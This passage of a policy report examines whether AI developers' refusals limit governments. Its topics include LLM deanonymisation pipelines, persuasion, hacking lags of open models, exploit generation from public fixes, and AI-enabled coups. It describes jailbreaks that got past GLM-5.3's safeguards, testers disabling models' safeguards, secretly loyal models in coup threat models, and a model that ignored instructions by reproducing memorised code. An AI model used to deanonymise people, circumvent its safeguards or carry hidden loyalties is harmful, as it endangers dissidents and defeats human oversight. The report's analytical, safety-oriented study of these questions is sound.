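The legal dispute over ELITE isn't about the model's ability either. A more accurate model would send fewer officers to the wrong house, but it couldn't make an unlawful raid legal. Federal rules require extra safeguards, such as testing before use and a way to appeal, when an AI tool's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. DHS decided that ELITE's output doesn't meet that test, because officers check the addresses and do a full investigation. In January 2026 it made similar exceptions for 46 of about 200 active uses of AI. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public record contains nothing on ELITE's accuracy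 or its safeguards for human review.

### Identifying anonymous writers

Until recently, finding out who was behind an anonymous account took an investigator hours of reading. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated this work. In their largest test across two websites, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

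The method first uses a language model to summarise what each account reveals about its owner. Embedding software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, which makes it quick to find the 100 accounts most similar to a given profile. Next, a cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, picks the most likely match from the 100, or none. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 examines that pair and gives a confidence level for the match, and the researchers discard the less confident matches until they reach the accuracy they want.

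| Method | People found when 90% of matches are right | People found when 99% of matches are right |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching on listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With GPT-5.2, brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With GPT-5.2, long reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The longer reasoning lets an agency find a quarter more people if it can tolerate only one wrong name in a hundred, but makes no difference if it can tolerate one in ten. The stronger methods' results also decline less as the number of accounts grows. When the number rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people found at 90% accuracy fell from 68% to 55% with GPT-5.2, and from 48% to 27% with embeddings alone. For 100 million accounts, the researchers roughly project 27% with GPT-5.2 and zero with embeddings.

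Lermen and colleagues did not try older reasoning models in place of GPT-5.2, so their results don't show how old a model could be and still do the same work. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. In June 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was about level with it. A government that OpenAI refused could therefore probably run much the same method with GLM-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2's release.

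Older components can also do much of the work of identifying people. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half and tried to match them. Working from summaries written by the much newer Gemini 3 Pro, an OpenAI embedding model from January 2024 placed the right person among the top 15 of 10,000 candidates about 80% of the time. A police officer could then read those 15 summaries without further help from AI.

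These tests are easier than most real searches. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and in the main tests every person had an account to find. A government looking for a dissident may be searching a database that doesn't contain the right person at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case:

share of matches that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

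Here π is the share of writers who are in the database. TPR is the share of those writers whom the method names correctly, and FMR is the share it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of writers outside the database to whom the method gives a name.

The researchers report that even if only one writer in 10,000 is in the database, the method still finds at least 9% of the writers who are in it, and 90% of its matches are right. That requires it to wrongly name only about one in a million of the writers who aren't in the database. The test had 5,000 such writers, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if the method named none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.06% (the 95% upper bound), and at that rate only about 1.5% of its matches would be right. So the test doesn't show that a search of a whole population would mostly identify the right people.

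Developers would also struggle to enforce a refusal here. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. When they gave an AI agent web access and simply asked it to identify people from edited Hacker News profiles, it found 67% of them with 90% accuracy, for $1 to $4 a profile. An agency could do the same through an ordinary account unless the developer noticed.

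Governments often have a simpler way to identify a user. If the law lets an agency demand the user's details from the website, the agency may not need AI.

### Censorship and political control

The Chinese government used AI against protest well before language models were capable. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether face recognition helped the government stay in control. According to ScienceBlog, they collected 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events, and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more face recognition after unrest in their area, and those purchases reduced later unrest.

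A city with face-recognition cameras and few protests might have had few protests anyway, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the cameras mattered. Good weather brings people onto the streets and makes protests more likely, but it had less of this effect in places that had bought more face recognition.

All the purchases in the study date from before ChatGPT, so the software was much weaker than what any second-tier company can sell today. Police forces also bought high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the software probably doesn't account for all of the effect on protest. And face recognition can discourage protest without being very accurate, as long as people believe it will identify them.

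The contracts helped the suppliers too. MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent while boosting the country's capacity for innovation. If the same happens with language models, a developer that refuses government work may help a willing rival improve. But the evidence comes from Chinese face-recognition companies, and Western developers have large commercial markets that could matter more to them than government contracts.

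Open models are probably good enough for tasks that involve text. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently Chinese, that had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool. The tool searched Western social media for calls to protest against China, and OpenAI believed it ran on one of Meta's Llama models. The operators could therefore have kept using the tool after losing ChatGPT, and would have had to replace only their programming assistant, which is easy to do.

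Censors mostly need to know whether a post concerns a forbidden subject, which is another classification task. They have plenty of labelled examples in the posts they have already deleted. A better model helps most when people use irony or new slang to get around the rules. Even then, a censor who doesn't mind deleting harmless posts can block anything doubtful. China has several of the strongest open-weight developers, so refusals by American developers matter little to it.

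Checking employees for disloyalty is technically similar. Fortune (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that DOGE used AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in federal workers' communications, including at the Environmental Protection Agency. DOGE did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Small models can judge the tone of a text fairly well, but they would make many errors across a large number of messages. If staff write a million harmless messages a week and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, managers would receive 10,000 false accusations every week. That makes the model a poor tool for finding disloyal staff, but it may work well enough for frightening people into silence, because staff can't tell which messages it will flag.

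### Political persuasion

A better model might be expected to have a clear advantage in propaganda because it can argue better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested this in three experiments led by Britain's AI Security Institute with several universities. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

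Larger models were slightly more persuasive, shifting opinions by about 1.6 points more for each tenfold increase in training compute. Among models that their developers had trained heavily for conversation, size had no reliable benefit. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the much larger GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them by only 8.6 points, so changing the training made more difference than using a much larger model.

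Training for persuasion made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, the reward model, picked the one it predicted would do most to change the person's mind. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a three-point gain would otherwise require about 75 times as much training compute.

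The same procedure added only 0.6 points on average to models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained heavily. A government that puts in the effort can therefore close much of the gap, even if its rivals do the same. But simply training the open models on successful past conversations didn't help, so the government has to choose the right method.

The small model improved by using a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations. If OpenAI refused, the government would have to train an open-weight model as the reward model instead, and it might predict people's reactions less well. The government would also have to collect thousands of conversations and generate 12 replies for each one it used, but a state could do all of this without difficulty.

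Telling a model to offer facts and evidence also raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a larger gain than tenfold more compute would bring. Personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. This suggests that a government with files on all its citizens would gain little by giving those files to its chatbot.

Whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A health ministry promoting vaccination would have reason to pay for a better model or human fact-checkers, while a propagandist might not care about the inaccuracies.

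These results come from people who were paid to talk to a chatbot, and a government would first have to get citizens into such a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. For most governments, control of television or a popular app probably matters more than another point or two of persuasion. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so more recent ones may have a larger advantage.

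### Weapons that pick their own targets

Drones in Ukraine use image software small enough to run on a cheap onboard chip. Typically, a pilot selects a target on the video feed and the drone then follows it. The drone steers itself through the last few hundred metres because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

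A large language model would be the wrong tool for that last stretch. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so it would travel 56 metres if a model took two seconds to answer. The software has to update its aim many times a second, on little power and without a connection. OpenAI's decision to keep its model in the cloud prevents that model from steering a drone, but a drone can steer without it.

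The Ukrainian pilot still chooses the target, so this isn't a fully autonomous weapon. An old image model can also choose targets, though crudely. Developers can train it on pictures of a target, such as a tank, and let the drone attack anything that looks similar within a set area. Whether this works depends heavily on the area. At sea or on an empty battlefield, the drone may hit mostly military targets. In a town, it can mistake a tractor for a tank. The enemy can put out decoys in any of these places.

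A language model could help more before the attack, when there is more time and a model on a nearby computer could do the work. It could turn a commander's orders into a plan for many drones, or compare a target with maps and intelligence reports to check that the building isn't a hospital. A better model would probably make fewer serious mistakes.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare people who are surrendering. An image model that recognises a rifle can't tell whether the man carrying it is about to put it down. There is little public evidence that any model, old or new, can make such judgements reliably in combat. If the leading developers refused to supply their models, a careful military might lose a useful check on its targets, but a military willing to attack whatever its software recognises could carry on without those developers.

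## Which tasks need the newest models?

Software that recognises tanks keeps working because tanks look much the same from one month to the next. But a foreign ministry's computer network can change overnight, and by the time an intelligence agency tries to break in, the ministry may have used a newer AI model to find and fix its security flaws. Hacking is a competitive task, and testers have measured it better than any other.

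### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. The four-month figure comes from 70 short exercises, which each model could attempt five times. AISI rates 18 of the exercises as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, eight as needing an expert with at least ten years in the field, and the rest as somewhere in between. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

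The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than exercises.

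Other testers get similar results. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, vary more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an Epoch AI index that covers only hacking. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the lag at about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

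| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | open models in general | 5.7 months |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The gap has probably narrowed since 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September of that year were six to ten months behind the frontier. But AISI warned that its new result did not show whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 were among the largest AISI had ever seen.

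Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived five months after it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But it also has an interest in making its own model look hard to match, so its finding that the two performed almost equally well is fairly credible.

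According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A willing supplier may therefore be able to shorten its lag on the one task a government wants done, even if it stays further behind in general.

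High scores may overstate what such a model can do, though. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both at building attacks that exploit flaws. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. A model that does well on old flaws because it remembers the answers may do badly on new ones.

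Extra computing can make up for some of the lag. Lyptus found that with two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and that with ten million it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. The length of task that frontier models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, using five times as many tokens was equivalent to ten months of progress, which is more than the whole lag. An agency could try giving an older model more tokens too, at least against targets that don't defend themselves.

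### What the joint test of Kimi K3 found

The gap looks much wider when a test requires the model to complete an attack. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, a model receives a version that contains it and has to build the most powerful attack it can, earning partial credit for each milestone. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

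An agency that wants to take over somebody's browser gains nothing from an attack that gets a third of the way. K3's partial score made it look somewhat weaker than the leading models, but it was useless for this purpose. K3 failed on all 41 flaws, but if they are a fair sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper bound). That might be enough for an agency with hundreds of possible targets, but hardly for one targeting a single person.

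The second test was The Last Ones. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

Both tests have limits. In the second, the attacker starts with access to a network that has no active defenders and contains a route its designers built in. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

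The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which block many hacking requests from ordinary customers. A government would need the developer's help to get the same performance, and a developer that refuses wouldn't provide that help. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Three months later, Irregular found a similar gap with newer models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten. AsiaOne notes that the two sets of attacks were not identical, but a difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

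### Weak targets and published fixes

One success in ten attempts is enough against a target that doesn't monitor for attacks. If K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an agency that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. But a well-defended target would notice the first few failures and cut off the attacker.

Open models can also exploit known flaws. A published fix reveals what was wrong with the old version of the software, and attackers can use this against anyone who hasn't updated. Fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser can appear in public code before Mozilla ships them to any ordinary user. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. They gave it up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came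 out.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. These attacks let the attacker read files on a user's computer if the user visited a malicious page. The quickest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Z.ai released the model in August, before these versions came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. This makes the study better evidence than a benchmark of old flaws.

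The attacks were harder than that price suggests. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be more difficult.

Ament and colleagues spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a better open model might succeed. Still, a government that wanted to spy on a journalist in October 2026 could probably have done so with an open model if she used Firefox, and might have needed a newer one if she used Chrome.

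Frontier models had this kind of ability earlier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview studied 18 Firefox fixes and produced eight attacks that achieved code execution. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes for Windows, where outsiders can't read the source code. After Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models, they could also build some of these attacks, but fewer than Mythos Preview.

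Attacking people who are slow to update their software is a threshold task, so refusal by the leading developers would have delayed a government by several months in 2026. Refusal now would do little to protect someone whose phone or browser is a year out of date.

### Finding flaws before the defenders do

A new flaw in well-defended software is worth most to the first person who finds it. Firefox is again an example of how quickly the supply of such flaws can change. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, about a fifth as many as it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

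Mythos Preview then found far more flaws. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that a single release in April fixed 271 flaws that the model found in its first evaluation (Willison, 2026). He believed that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively.

The better model explains only part of the increase from 22 to 271. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to much better techniques for steering the models and filtering out their false reports. An agency could develop such techniques for an older model, but defenders would already have fixed the flaws that were easiest for Mythos Preview to find.

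Anthropic deliberately gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were available to attackers. If defenders fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, an attacker who got an equally good model four months later would find 41% of them still open (0.8⁴), and one who got it after seven months would find 21%. The real repair rate is uncertain, and programmers keep introducing flaws in new code.

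Every published fix also gives attackers using older models a clue about the flaw, so the defenders' head start leaves fewer targets in organisations that update quickly but more in those that don't. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome release updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

An agency can also keep a newly found flaw secret and use it until someone else finds it. This makes the newest models more valuable to a government, because they can find flaws that defenders with older tools will miss.

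### Codebreaking

In codebreaking, a single discovery can decide a contest. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack.

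Halving the strength severely weakens a key because each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. With 64 bits it takes about 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded government could realistically manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery gave no government a system to break into.

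An agency that found the weakness first could have kept it secret in the hope that HAWK would become a standard. If it did, the agency could have forged signatures, for example to make malicious software look genuine, until somebody else noticed. An agency with a model several months behind would have had little chance of this, because Anthropic published the weakness before such an agency would have had a model good enough to find it.

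Spy agencies can record encrypted messages now and read them later if a model finds a way to break the encryption. Switching to a new encryption method doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. For a government interested in what its opponents wrote years ago, a six-month lag means only that it reads the messages six months later. Once a researcher publishes an attack on an encryption method, anyone can use it without the model that found it.

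### The National Security Agency and Mythos

American agencies have made an effort to get the newest model for hacking. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, June 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to attack foreign targets, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers embedded in the agency. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which a few months earlier had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and begun removing its products. Foreign hacking wasn't one of the two uses Anthropic had refused, so the company didn't break a promise by helping.

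Other outlets confirm that the agency had access to the model, but not that it used the model to attack anyone. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer version. This happened because the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its latest models, and Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all customers.

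The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a test on the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's head, told a hearing that the tool got into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". The NSA declined to comment. If Warner's account is accurate, Mythos can break into systems that people have tried hard to protect, which the tests on undefended networks couldn't show.

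Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, found that agencies across the government, not just intelligence agencies, were asking for Mythos after the White House had tried to ban Anthropic's products.

None of this proves that the agencies needed Mythos, because people usually take the best tool they are offered. Over 100 security experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open ones. They wanted the administration to lift its restrictions, which gave them a reason to play down how special the models were. Nobody has reported whether an older model could have broken into the same classified systems.

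### Replacing officials and soldiers

No model can yet run a ministry or an army with only a handful of people. A government with such a model could do things its staff would refuse to do. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new government, but civil servants ignored its orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to use force and officials to carry out policy. These people can refuse, resign, leak or change sides, so a leader has to keep enough of them willing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, the leader no longer needs their consent.

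The three authors see several ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief could demand an AI workforce that obeys only them. Someone with access to the training process could give a model secret loyalties that persist when other organisations adopt it. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI abilities that help it seize power. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

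Coup plotters might not need to replace a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A modest number of obedient machines might be enough too, if everyone else hesitated. A critic could reply that the other side would also have AI, and that the machines would depend on power stations and data centres still run by people. Those people could refuse to cooperate, but there would be far fewer of them than in an ordinary army or civil service.

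How much the newest model matters depends on how many people a leader can keep without too much risk that one of them exposes an illegal plan. Suppose an agency has 100,000 staff, and the share of them it still needs equals the share of the work that AI can't do alone. Suppose also that each remaining person has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others.

| Work that AI does alone | People still needed | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
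|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, and a real leader would keep the most loyal people. But the table shows why a small difference in ability could be decisive. A model that does 95% of the work is excellent for cutting costs but still leaves thousands of people who can stop a plot. Moving from 95% to 99% makes secrecy about 50 times as likely in this example. An older model could be good enough for almost everything an honest ministry does and still be too weak for a conspiracy.

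### How far apart the leading models are

Tests of open-ended work suggest that such differences can be large even among the best models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and GPT-6 Astra.

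All three models came out within a few months of one another. On many standard tests, customers would hardly notice the difference between the leading models, but here Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as either of the others. The gap grows when an operation depends on several projects succeeding. If it needs three and each succeeds independently, Fable 5.2 would complete all three about 7% of the time, and the others about 0.9%.

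Anthropic published the comparison to promote its own model, and ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Freelance projects also leave out much of what an agency does. They have a client, a clear brief and an end, while a tax office has to deal with people who lie to it and keep its decisions consistent for years. But an agency can break its work into smaller, more routine pieces than the projects in the index. Even Fable 5.2 fails on most of those projects, so the index is no evidence that a government could dismiss most of its officials today. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, though, so that could change quickly.

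Replacing soldiers may depend more on having enough robots than on having the newest model. A force that has to guard buildings, search houses and arrest people needs thousands of robots that can move through a crowded street, and no AI developer can supply those just by signing a contract. Models are getting better at judging physical objects, at least in pictures. On Epoch AI's test using photos of furniture assembly, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. Judging photos is much easier than handling a riot, but if somebody builds the robots, the software for them may not stay scarce for long.

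### How long a refusal would last

Suppose one company develops a model that can replace most of a government's staff, and refuses to supply it for that purpose. If another leading developer is willing, the government may have to wait only a month or two. Waiting for an open-weight model instead would take four to seven months if the lag is the same as for hacking, and perhaps ten if the lag is as long as the highest estimates for difficult work.

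Training can make a model less willing to help with a coup, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to do this. The protection would be weak in an open-weight model, since a government could retrain it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards against hacking 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

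The wait could also be longer than past lags suggest, because a model that can replace officials can probably speed up its developer's research too. But a government with good contacts might learn about the model before the developer announced it, and could start pressing the company or looking for another supplier then.

Relying on refusal also means assuming that the danger comes from the customer. In some cases Davidson and colleagues consider, the people who seize power run the AI company and already have the newest model.

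## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

In 2026, during a war with Iran, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks. The case is the best public evidence of how long it takes a government to switch to a willing supplier. It is less useful for judging how good a substitute has to be, because the main replacements came from other frontier developers.

### The dispute

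The Pentagon issued an AI strategy on 9 January, before its dispute with Anthropic became public (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

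A senior official told Axios that both exceptions had large grey areas. The official said the military couldn't negotiate individual cases with a supplier or have Claude block something unexpectedly. Anthropic replied that neither exception related to current operations. If that is right, the Pentagon replaced Claude in work that Anthropic was willing to support.

On 27 February Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude. O'Brien and Toropin explain in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) that the label is meant for products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic interprets it as barring contractors from using Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. The formal notice followed in early March, and Anthropic sued.

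Two courts reached opposite conclusions. In late August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a challenge under a different law, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

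In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the designation was retaliation against Anthropic and a warning to other companies (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). If they are right, the government can defeat refusals not only by replacing a developer that refuses but also by making others afraid to refuse.

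### What Claude did on classified networks

Anthropic had a long head start. It was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In June 2025 it announced new versions of Claude, called Claude Gov. These could run in top-secret environments, according to a person familiar with the product cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic says it customised them to handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security.

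This may partly explain why the official conceded to Axios that competitors were "just behind" for specialised government work. A rival could have had an equally capable general model but lacked the clearance and customisation.

Defense One (2026) counted two large models on the classified networks at the start of 2026, but only Claude was a frontier model. Many accounts call Claude the only large model there at the time.

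Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, where it made large amounts of raw information readable. It wasn't connected to weapons and couldn't command them.

Claude still helped choose targets. Capital Brief relays a Washington Post report that Claude was embedded in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which was producing and ranking targets for the campaign in Iran. Malwarebytes (2026) cites reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, analyse targets and model operations. A person made the final decision, but a poor summary could have led that person to choose the wrong building.

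Staff also used Claude for ordinary office work, searching large datasets with it and writing software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Most of these are graded tasks, so a weaker model could have kept them going.

Losing Claude still alarmed the department. Emil Michael, its technology chief, described a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they depended on one company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

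### The replacement by date

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration, so finding a willing supplier was not the Pentagon's main problem in replacing Claude.

Forecasts of the remaining work varied widely. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the military's networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Defense One's sources expected it to take months to get an equally powerful tool onto those networks. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected the department to need over a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, March 2026).

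Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) compares replacing Claude to removing distrusted suppliers from telephone networks, which has taken months or years.

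| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk | none |
| Start of March | Trials of rival models begin | 3 days |
| 20 March | The Marine Corps says it won't use Claude in Maven | 3 weeks |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies | 2 months |
| Late May | The military still relies heavily on Claude in Maven | 3 months |
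| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok reach the unclassified portal | 6 months |
| 10 September | About 90% of classified work has moved | 6½ months |

The figure of about 90% comes from Michael, who told reporters that the rest would follow by the end of September, slightly later than Trump's deadline. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or queries, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

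The date Maven switched is also uncertain. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described heavy use of Claude in Maven on 25 May. Both can be right if Maven switched in June or early July. Replacing Claude in its most important military use would then have taken three to four and a half months.

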